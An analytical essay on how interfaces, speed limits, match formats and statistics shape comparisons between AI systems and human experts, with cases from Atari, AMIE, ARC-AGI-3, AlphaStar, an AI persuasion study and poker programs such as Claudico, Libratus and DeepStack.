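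Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, a leading program of the time, with all 18 actions and sticky actions, and removed the signal that marked a lost life during training. Its median score, measured against the world records, fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. This drop of 1.6 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point improvement from DQN to Rainbow. It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to allowing all 18 actions, because the retest changed several rules together and also averaged over many games, whereas the original report had picked the best version of the program.

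The time limit had also worked against the program, because world records take hours of play and tests usually stopped after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues lifted the limit, Rainbow's mean result rose from 17% to 25% of the record, and it beat the record in three of 58 games instead of one. Some later papers, including *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), also used the records as their reference. By 2021, the best programs had reached a median of about half the record.

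### Doctors at a keyboard

An interface can also handicap the human experts. Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE against 20 primary care doctors in a 2025 study in *Nature*. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or a doctor by text chat, without knowing which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

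AMIE normally works by text chat, but most doctors don't see patients that way. In person, a doctor can hear a cough, notice that someone is pale, press on the stomach to see where it hurts, and use her tone of voice to reassure the patient. The doctors in the study couldn't do any of this through a chat window, while AMIE lost nothing because it never had these abilities. The study warned that the format was unfamiliar to clinicians.

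The handicap probably didn't affect all the results equally. When the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own chats. So the doctors had gathered enough information by typing, and AMIE's lead in diagnosis came mostly from how it interpreted that information. Ratings for empathy and manner are more doubtful, since they depend heavily on how comfortable someone is with writing. The comparison is still fair for a service that offers advice by chat, because a doctor working there would use the same interface, but it can't show that AMIE would do better than a doctor who sees the patient in person.

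### ARC-AGI-3 and the scaffold as an interface

ARC-AGI-3 keeps the controls simple so that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens while the player thinks.

Members of the public with no special training set the human baseline at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants tried 414 candidate games between them. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute cutoff and no outside tools. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably makes the human results look slightly better.

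A person sees the grid as a picture. A language model typically gets it as 4,096 cell values and has to work out that some of the cells form, say, a movable block. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this matters by rebuilding five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on withheld games in the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer steps than the model. Some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, so the text versions weren't exact equivalents. The public games are also easier than the withheld ones. Even so, a difference that large suggests the grid accounts for a good part of the gap between people and the model.

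The ARC Prize Foundation takes the opposite view. It argues that perceiving the grid doesn't limit the models, because a handcrafted scaffold was enough for Opus 4.6 to do well on one game. But that scaffold, built at Duke University, let the model write and run programs to search and transform its record of earlier moves. This changed the interface in the model's favor, since the human testers had no such tool. The result shows that a model can cope with the grid when it has help, but the grid may still hinder a model without it.

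Another reason for some caution about results from outside scaffolds is that most researchers can't get the 110 withheld games. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its agent on the 25 public ones. The foundation refuses to list public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a script that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

Other scaffolds only give the model something that people already have. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, while the standard set-up gave 70.3%. The adapted set-up, like the one for the first Astra model, keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. People also remember their reasoning between turns, so the higher score is the better one to compare with theirs.

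The line between a model and its scaffold is also partly a business decision. In official runs the foundation gives models no tools, but it can't see what a company's own software does before the answer comes back. It expects companies to eventually build the best ideas from scaffolds into that software. If OpenAI moved the adapter's memory there, the model's standard score would presumably rise by many points, even though the model had not changed.

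## Reaction speed and rate of output

A machine can beat a person by being faster, without having better ideas. Speed has several parts, and a contest can be even on one but very uneven on another.

- Reaction delay is the time between an event and the response to it.
- Average rate is the number of actions over a long stretch, such as a whole game. Video game players measure it in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute.
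- Peak rate is the highest rate over a short window, such as five seconds.
- Precision is how reliably an action does what the player intended.
- Throughput is the amount of output produced per unit of time, such as words per minute in a conversation.

Suppose two players, Anna and Ben, both average 300 actions per minute (APM) over one minute of a game. Anna takes five actions every second. Ben plays at 200 APM for 50 seconds and then fights a ten-second battle at 800 APM. During the battle he takes about 133 actions and she takes 50. If the battle decides the game, their equal averages are very weak evidence that the match was even.

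Reaction delay can matter even when a task requires few actions. In 2011, IBM's question-answering program Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants can buzz in only after the host finishes reading the clue, and anyone who presses too early is briefly locked out. Watson got an electronic signal when the buzzers opened and pressed its button mechanically, while the humans had to watch for a light or guess when the host would stop talking. Watson was therefore likely to buzz in first when all three knew an answer, so its winnings exaggerated how much more it knew. A written quiz in which everyone answered every clue would have measured the difference in knowledge better.

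### AlphaStar's average and its bursts

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. The game runs in real time, so a player who controls individual units well in battle (called "micro") can beat a larger army. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. Everyone played as Protoss, one of the game's three races, which was MaNa's speciality but not TLO's.

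DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that its StarCraft II program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, the professional players it beat. The program took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its interface.

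These figures are all averages, which hide bursts of speed. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than TLO's or MaNa's. It also explained that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, which makes MaNa's the better comparison.

According to the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019), AlphaStar was limited to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use most of them within a single second. Viewers saw the game's counter reach 900 and even 1,500 APM. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises one critic's analysis as showing more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time. AlphaStar may still have kept to its limit, because the game counts some commands more than once.

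Korzekwa checked the replays to see what each side was doing during its fastest moments. In the second game against MaNa, the human was ahead on both of the usual measures of speed, with a higher average APM (270 to AlphaStar's 180) and a higher five-second peak (615 to 495). MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game.

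Players often make unnecessary actions, possibly to keep their fingers warm. When Korzekwa tried this against the game's built-in opponent, his average rose from 50 to 130 actions per minute (APM), and he played about as well as before.

He then examined 15 replays of matches between professionals, looking separately at bursts in and out of combat. Outside combat, players often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly around 200 to 350, though some were higher. After setting aside wasted clicks and orders to factories, he couldn't confirm that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. In every game it won against MaNa, its best burst was close to 500 or higher. One human professional won a match with no recorded combat burst above 215.

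A player at 500 APM gives about 42 commands in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 for the usual human range. The actual difference is larger, because AlphaStar sent its orders directly to the game and never misclicked. A human who gives 29 commands in five seconds with a mouse will probably get some of them wrong.

Korzekwa's figures are rough because he isn't an expert player, he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the window is only five seconds long. But he deliberately picked players known for speed, which should have raised the human figures. He thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he is less sure than many of DeepMind's critics were.

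At the very least, DeepMind's averages didn't justify its conclusion. But speed alone wasn't enough. Irpan points out that older StarCraft programs used thousands of actions per minute (APM) and were still nowhere near professional level. AlphaStar also had to judge when to attack and when to retreat, and it did this well.

Speed and strategy are hard to separate because speed changes which strategies are good. AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, fast units that can teleport short distances. Stalkers normally lose to Immortals, a sturdier unit. In the fourth game MaNa had Immortals, and AlphaStar beat them by running three groups of Stalkers in and out of the fight at the same time. Building so many Stalkers may have been an excellent decision for AlphaStar but a terrible one for any human.

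### Seeing the whole map

AlphaStar's interface gave it another advantage in these ten games by saving it time. A human player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar saw everything within range of any of its units at once, so it never had to spend an action on looking around and could easily run battles in several places.

AlphaStar received its information from the game software as a list. In one game MaNa built Dark Templars, which are invisible except for a faint shimmer that a busy player can easily miss. Irpan says AlphaStar began building the units that detect them as soon as they came within range. The list included what they were and where they were.

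DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. That may be true, but a human has to move the camera for each shift, which AlphaStar didn't have to do.

Better evidence came from training two new versions, one with the whole-map view and one that had to move a camera. After seven days, the camera version was almost as strong as the other on DeepMind's internal rating. This suggests that the whole-map view gave little advantage, at least in games between programs. But the experiment changed the camera, not the bursts or precision of the clicking, so it can't support DeepMind's claim that a superior click rate had nothing to do with the wins.

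### The live loss to MaNa

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a camera version live and won. Korzekwa considers three explanations:

- Controlling a camera was too much for the program. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army.
- It had trained for only half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. Versions with that little training, the ones that had faced TLO, lost 94% of their games against the later ones.
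- AlphaStar had always had weaknesses that a good human could exploit, and by his sixth game MaNa had found one.

Korzekwa favours the first two, but DeepMind's own ratings make both less convincing. DeepMind rated the camera version above 7,000 and the versions that beat MaNa in December just under 7,000. If the rating is right and describes the program that played live, then MaNa's opponent in January was about as strong as the ones that had beaten him five times in a row.

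The third explanation fits these numbers better. Programs earned their ratings by playing other programs, so a weakness that only a human would think to exploit wouldn't lower those ratings. MaNa kept harassing AlphaStar's base, and the program never responded sensibly. But this was only one game. To settle the matter, DeepMind would have needed MaNa to play many games against both new versions, without telling him which was which.

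### Twenty-two actions in five seconds

DeepMind then tightened the rules. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a new AlphaStar that uses a camera and can take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. The January limit allowed 50, and moving the camera now counts as an action.

Even the limit of 22 actions in five seconds is easy to misread. DeepMind explained in an October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), that one of these actions can add up to three to the game's own APM counter. The limit is therefore 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count, but could be as much as 792 APM by the game's. A stated limit means little unless the report also says which counter was used.

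The new version of AlphaStar had lower peaks than its human opponents. When it played as the Zerg race, it averaged 259 APM on the game's counter and its opponents averaged 317. In the fastest 0.1% of moments, AlphaStar exceeded 823 and the humans exceeded 1,663. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because a person can repeat an order dozens of times a second by holding down a key. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* makes a similar point about wasted human actions. Korzekwa's look at some of the new replays is more reassuring, since the fastest burst he noticed was 380 APM, outside combat.

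The average reaction delay also hides unusually fast responses and long lapses, both of which a human opponent would notice. AlphaStar decided in advance when it would next look at the game, on average 370 ms later, and then took about 110 ms to act on what it saw. It could respond in little more than a tenth of a second if something happened just before a look, but might take half a second or, occasionally, several seconds if it happened just after one.

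Under these conditions, AlphaStar played anonymously against consenting players on the game's European server. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, and above 99.8% of ranked players.

That is a very strong result, but it is not the same as beating the best players. As a check on their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier AlphaStar. By their formula, he would have a 54% chance of winning a game against the Protoss version and an 81% chance against the Zerg version.

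The difference can't all be attributed to speed. TLO had been playing his weaker race in December, and DeepMind had changed much more than the speed limit. The new AlphaStar had a camera and played all three races on four maps, instead of one race on one map.

Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit on AlphaStar's action rate by itself, in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss. Lowering the limit far enough made AlphaStar much weaker. More surprisingly, raising it also made AlphaStar somewhat weaker. They suggest that when more actions are allowed, training goes toward perfecting micro (the control of individual units), so the program learns fewer strategies.

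TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, saw something similar. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied play soon after the limits were introduced. Irpan had guessed in February that tighter limits might have this effect. So the speed limit changed what the program learned, as well as making the match look fair.

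### Isn't speed part of the skill?

Some players think the argument about APM is misguided. Being good at StarCraft, they say, largely means working out the right move quickly. MaNa reaches 600 APM when warming up, so thinking time, not hand speed, must be what limits him in a battle. Professionals also beat amateurs by thinking faster, and nobody calls that unfair. On this view, AlphaStar was simply better at the skill StarCraft tests.

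StarCraft would be a different game if fast decisions didn't count. Choi, one of AlphaStar's developers, makes the same point about chess in the thesis *AlphaStar* (2020). With unlimited time, chess becomes a brute-force search, and with a microsecond per move there is hardly any room for planning.

The 600 APM argument is weaker than it seems, because tapping the same two keys repeatedly is much easier than clicking accurately on ten different moving units. In a battle, human players are limited by both thinking time and mouse control, and AlphaStar didn't have to use a mouse. Humans also can't do everything at once, so they have to decide what to neglect, and their opponents try to exploit the choice. A program that hardly needs to neglect anything avoids one of the game's main strategic problems.

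AlphaStar's speed was a legitimate way to win at StarCraft, but it undermined the particular claim that DeepMind made. Irpan thinks viewers got so angry because DeepMind had told them that AlphaStar's speed was within human limits, and then they watched it do things no human could. He suspects that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had used thousands of actions per minute throughout and DeepMind had said so.

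### Persuasion at machine speed and at human speed

DeepMind never had professionals play versions of AlphaStar that differed only in speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent experiment for conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with five classes of human persuader over 18,978 conversations.

In the first three of their four studies, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that talked about something non-political. Nobody told them which they had. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the proposal again. A persuader's effect is the shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with the non-political chat.

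The researchers worked hard to get good performances from the humans. They chose the "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which proposals to argue for, and the other classes argued for the same ones. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

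| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 extra per chat; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 extra per chat; same prizes | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
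| 43 of the same debaters, coached | £30 an hour; about £10 extra per chat; same prizes | About 8 more paid hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was ahead of every class and, in the first two studies, every individual. The best human estimate in those two studies was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI.

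During the coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at each point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

After these changes, the gap between the debaters and the AI in the same study fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The table shows a smaller drop, from 4.6 to 4.1, because the 4.6 compares the debaters with the AI's results pooled across studies. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the rest of the narrowing seems to reflect a slightly weaker performance by the AI the second time.

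Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to roughly match the debaters. The debaters had sent an average of 54 words after 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, but the constrained version sent 55 words after 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6.

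### What the slowed-down AI isolates

In the same study, the normal AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. The two versions had the same kind of instructions and argued for the same proposals, and the software assigned people to them at random, so the difference must come from the constraint. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has about the effect of AlphaStar's speed, because every comparison between AlphaStar and humans changed several things at once.

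However, the constraint made the messages both shorter and slower, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed an AI that wrote long messages slowly and one that wrote short messages immediately.

The researchers' best guess is that the amount of information matters. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who had talked to the constrained AI also rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, with smaller drops for enjoyment and feeling understood. These results fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't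 vary the number of claims separately from message length, so it remains a correlation.

There is also some doubt about how equal the equalised condition was. The models didn't reliably obey an instruction to write a certain number of words, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day:

today's target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. If they wanted 51 words and a model had averaged 57 by the halfway point, they would ask for 45 from then on. This makes the final averages match, but individual messages can still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. An average APM has the same weakness, though its effect is more limited with messages this short.

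The number of messages wasn't equal either. The constrained AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by message length gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the AI and roughly 280 for the debaters. This difference may have helped the AI a little.

The AI's instructions may also have held it back. The researchers had told it to rely on information, a strategy that earlier work had found best for an AI without limits on length or speed. A different strategy might work better under a limit of 55 words every minute and a half.

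The platform also slowed the humans. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep out chatbot text, and didn't let human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test persuaders with prepared answers, though a real campaigner might have a folder of them and be able to send 200 words in a few seconds. They also didn't test spoken conversation, where the AI's advantage in throughput would be far smaller because people talk several times faster than these debaters typed.

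With those reservations, the most natural reading is that the AI argued about as well per word as coached elite debaters and won because it could say much more in the same time.

### Why the unconstrained result still matters

The unconstrained result of 4.1 is as real as the constrained result of 0.0. Nobody who uses AI to change people's minds has a reason to make it wait 92 seconds between messages, so the unconstrained figure is the relevant one for judging whether a chatbot would move more votes than a volunteer in the same text conversation. The constrained figure shows where the advantage comes from.

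The experiment also gives a rough idea of what a speed limit would achieve. The slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. Such a limit would therefore remove less than a third of chatbots' effect. Chatbots could also still talk to thousands of people at once, which no debater can do and which the experiment didn't measure.

The fourth study tested behaviour instead of opinions. After a chat, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over several years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This study didn't include a slowed-down version of the AI, so it isn't clear that speed explains the difference. An earlier study had found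 that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the explanation for the opinion results may not apply to donations.

Influence outside an experiment also depends on whether people listen and whether they stay persuaded. Unlike most voters, these participants were paid to take part in a long conversation. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the first three studies, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. For donations, neither had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

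## Match rules and the number of games

The persuasion study drew on 18,978 conversations, but a match between a program and a champion often has five games or fewer. The conclusions that such a match can support depend on who chose the rules, how many games the two sides played, whether anyone would have published a defeat, and whether the humans knew they were facing a machine.

Developers usually organise these matches and know best what their program can't do, so the rules may avoid its weaknesses. OpenAI's changing rules about couriers and heroes are one example. A less obvious one comes from no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two hidden cards, shares up to five public ones and can bet any number of chips. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier matches between people and programs all reset both players' chips after every hand.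 This makes the hands easier to compare, but the program then needs a strategy for only one stack size. Poker players like the "freezeout" format, in which the game continues until somebody has lost all their chips, and the paper describes this format as much more challenging for AI.

Developers also decide which results the public hears about. DeepMind played AlphaStar's December matches behind closed doors, so it could have kept quiet about a defeat. This matters because a program exactly as good as its opponent has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five games in a row. If its developers hold ten private five-game matches, they have a 27% chance of at least one 5–0 win, which they could announce without mentioning the other matches. Nothing suggests that DeepMind did this, but outsiders can rule it out only when a company publishes all its matches.

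### What a short match can show

Suppose a program has the same chance *p* of winning every game and there are no draws. The exact 95% interval for *p* excludes any value that gives a score at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than a 2.5% chance. The chance of five straight wins is *p*⁵, which equals 0.025 when *p* is 0.478. After a 5–0 win, the interval therefore runs from 48% to 100%, which doesn't quite rule out that the program is slightly weaker than its opponent. A 6–0 win would rule this out, because the interval would start at 54%.

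Chess and Go players often express differences in strength in Elo points. If *s* is one side's share of the points, with a draw counting as half, the difference is

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997. That gives *s* = 0.583 and a small, very uncertain lead of about 58 Elo points. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, and an approximate 95% interval based on those six results puts its expected share of the match points between 19% and 98%. In Elo, that ranges from 250 points weaker than Kasparov to 660 points stronger. If wins, losses and draws had continued in the same proportions, it would have taken about 70 games to rule out that the two were equally strong.

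The same calculations for some other well-known matches give the following.

| Match | Score | 95% interval for the win rate | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2–0 | 16% to 100% | −290 or higher |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28% to 99% | −160 to +920 |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 | 5–0 | 48% to 100% | −15 or higher |
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa together | 10–0 | 69% to 100% | +140 or higher |

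A clean sweep puts no upper limit on the Elo difference, because the formula gives infinity when *s* is 1.

All these intervals assume, often wrongly, that the games are independent and that the chance of winning stays the same. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, a player who has beaten it once can repeat the winning moves, so ten losses to that player contain little more information than one. People also learn during a match, as MaNa may have done before he beat AlphaStar in their sixth game, and developers sometimes change the program between games. The score is then an average over different contests, and the interval may be a poor guide to the next one. The last row of the table has a further problem, since TLO was playing his weaker race and was probably an easier opponent than MaNa.

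### AlphaGo: a short match that held up

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 made it the first program to beat a human champion in a match of Go, according to Canaan and colleagues. But the score alone does not rule out that Lee was the stronger player.

The format did get one thing right by requiring all five games to be played whatever the score. AlphaGo won the first three, so an ordinary best-of-five match would have ended before Lee's win in the fourth game, the main evidence that the program could still go badly wrong.

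Later games leave little doubt that AlphaGo had overtaken the best humans by May 2017. Around the turn of that year, a newer version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all, which puts the lower end of the interval for its win rate at 94%. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. There are still only five games between Lee and the version he played, and the later results are weaker evidence about that version because DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime and the online games gave people very little time to think.

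A few months before the Lee match, AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. It won the five formal games 5–0 but the five faster, informal games only 3–2. DeepMind published both results, but most people remember the 5–0, which shows how much the choice of headline score can matter.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Five games of Go give far more information about skill than five hands of poker, because a weak poker player with good cards regularly beats a strong one. In spring 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four of the world's best specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les.

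To reduce the role of luck, the organisers used mirrored deals. They paired the humans and put the partners in separate rooms. When Polk played a hand against Claudico, Les played the same deal with the cards swapped, so that Claudico held Polk's cards. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which one human has a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000, while his partner has the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. Together, the results show that the program won more with the aces than the human did, whereas the first result alone would suggest that the human had played well.

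An earlier match shows how much luck mirrored hands can cancel out. In 2007 Ali Eslami and Phil Laak played mirrored hands against the program Polaris in limit hold'em, a simpler form of poker with fixed bets. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that Eslami finished $2,275 down and Laak $2,670 up, a combined lead of only $395. The humans won the match, with two sessions won, one lost and one drawn, but the 3,990 duplicated hands showed no statistically significant difference in skill.

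Because of the mirroring, the Claudico results also make more sense by pair than by player. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) lists three humans who finished ahead of Claudico and one, Les, who finished 80,482 chips behind. But Les had the reverse of Polk's cards, and together they finished 133,189 chips ahead. Kim and Li, the other pair, finished 599,524 ahead, so both pairs beat the program.

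The humans' total lead was 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, here 100 chips.) Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, calls this a relatively decisive win and says it was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Carnegie Mellon announced a "statistical tie", which Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, called a tremendous achievement. Science News ran a similarly favourable headline, *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*. Polk disagreed, writing, "I'd say the humans have the edge" (quoted in Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*).

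Polk had the better argument. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two sides are equal. If Ganzfried's levels refer to a two-sided test, the 95% interval for the humans' advantage ran from about zero, or slightly below, to almost 20 big blinds per 100 hands. The data were barely compatible with equality, and just as compatible with a crushing human advantage. Sandholm also pointed out that the lead was less than half a percent of the $170 million in play money the players had bet. That percentage doesn't show whether the lead was luck, because a small edge can be very reliable over enough bets.

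Whether the humans' lead was statistically significant also depended on the length of the match. At the same win rate, it would have been significant at the 95% level after 120,000 hands. It would also have been significant if the match had stopped after 42,100 hands. Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported that the humans led by 626,892 chips at that point. They had won 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands by then, but won only 2.8 per 100 over the remaining hands. Nobody chose the stopping point to suit the result, since Walters and Watts (2015), in *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence*, had announced the 80,000 hands on the opening day.

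It isn't clear why the lead grew so slowly in the second half. During the match, the developers had removed the program's very large bets because they thought it was bluffing with the wrong hands. But Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the humans' own analysis, Claudico had been profiting from those bets. Luck could also account for much of the slowdown. The humans were changing too. The Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) describes them playing from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often studying the day's hands for several hours afterwards.

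### Libratus: more hands and a bigger margin

In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon tried again with a new program, Libratus, which beat four specialists by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a lead this large would be extremely unlikely between equal players. That p-value corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 22 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus also beat each of the four specialists individually.

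The p-value calculation assumes that the hands were independent, but they weren't fully independent because both sides adapted during the match. Every night, Libratus's software identified the human bet sizes it handled worst, computed better replies to up to three of them, and added these to its strategy. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this problem and offer their confidence figures only as a guide to how much luck was involved. With a lead this big, the exact p-value hardly matters. But the winning program was updated overnight on a supercomputer, so the result doesn't show how the first day's version would have done if the humans had had 20 days to study it.

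### AIVAT: subtracting the luck

Playing for three weeks is expensive. AIVAT, a method that Burch and colleagues developed at the University of Alberta and Charles University in Prague, gets much more information out of each hand. It works like this:

1. Before the match, the evaluators fix a value function, which estimates how many chips the program will win or lose on average from any situation.
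2. For each card dealt, they take the average estimate over all the cards that could have come and subtract the estimate for the card that did come. They add the difference to the program's result, so a lucky card lowers its score and an unlucky one raises it.
3. They do the same for the program's own choices. Good poker involves some randomness. If the program bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time, the evaluators can correct for whether this happened to be one of those times.
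4. They replace the program's actual hidden cards with a weighted average over all the hidden cards it could have had. The weights reflect how likely the program was to play each of them in the same way. This is legitimate because the opponent couldn't see the cards and would have acted the same.

Leaving out the averaging in the last step, the adjusted result of a hand is

chips won + the sum of (average estimate before the event − estimate after it)

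Suppose one card is still to come. The program will win 100 chips with a good card and lose 60 with a bad one, and the two are equally likely, so its position is worth 20. If the value function estimates both outcomes correctly, the adjusted result is 100 + (20 − 100) = 20 after the good card and −60 + (20 + 60) = 20 after the bad one, so the adjustment removes all the luck. If the value function instead estimates the good card at 80 and the bad one still at −60, the average estimate is 10, and the adjusted results are 30 and 10. These still average 20, but they are 20 chips apart instead of 160.

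The method is unbiased because the corrections average out to zero, however bad the estimates are. Better estimates only reduce the noise. Some luck remains because nobody knows how often the human would have bluffed, so the evaluators can't correct for his random choices.

Burch and colleagues used AIVAT on DeepStack, a program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. By chip count, DeepStack won by 49 ± 22 big blinds per 100 hands, where ± gives the 95% interval. With AIVAT, the result was 48.6 ± 4.0. They report that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, although their printed intervals imply about 30. AIVAT can also change which player appears to be ahead in an individual match. Martin Sturc beat DeepStack by 51.5 ± 57.5 by chip count, but AIVAT put DeepStack ahead of him by 7.0 ± 11.9, a lead too small to show which of them was better.

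In a series of 28 freezeout tournaments, DeepStack and its human opponents won 14 each, so the score alone didn't show which side was better. AIVAT estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a tournament at 59%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

### How AIVAT can go wrong

The guarantee holds only if the evaluators choose the value function before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) adjusted the value function to fit 10,000 hands from a 2019 experiment with Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. With one version, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain in poker is another's loss. For each player, they also found one version that "proved" the player had won and another that "proved" the player had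 lost, both with extremely small p-values.

They stress that the original Pluribus analysis didn't do this. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands by chip count, with a standard error of 8.8. After adjustment with AIVAT, the result was a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, and the developers concluded that the program was superhuman. Outsiders can't repeat the full calculation because the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions aren't public.

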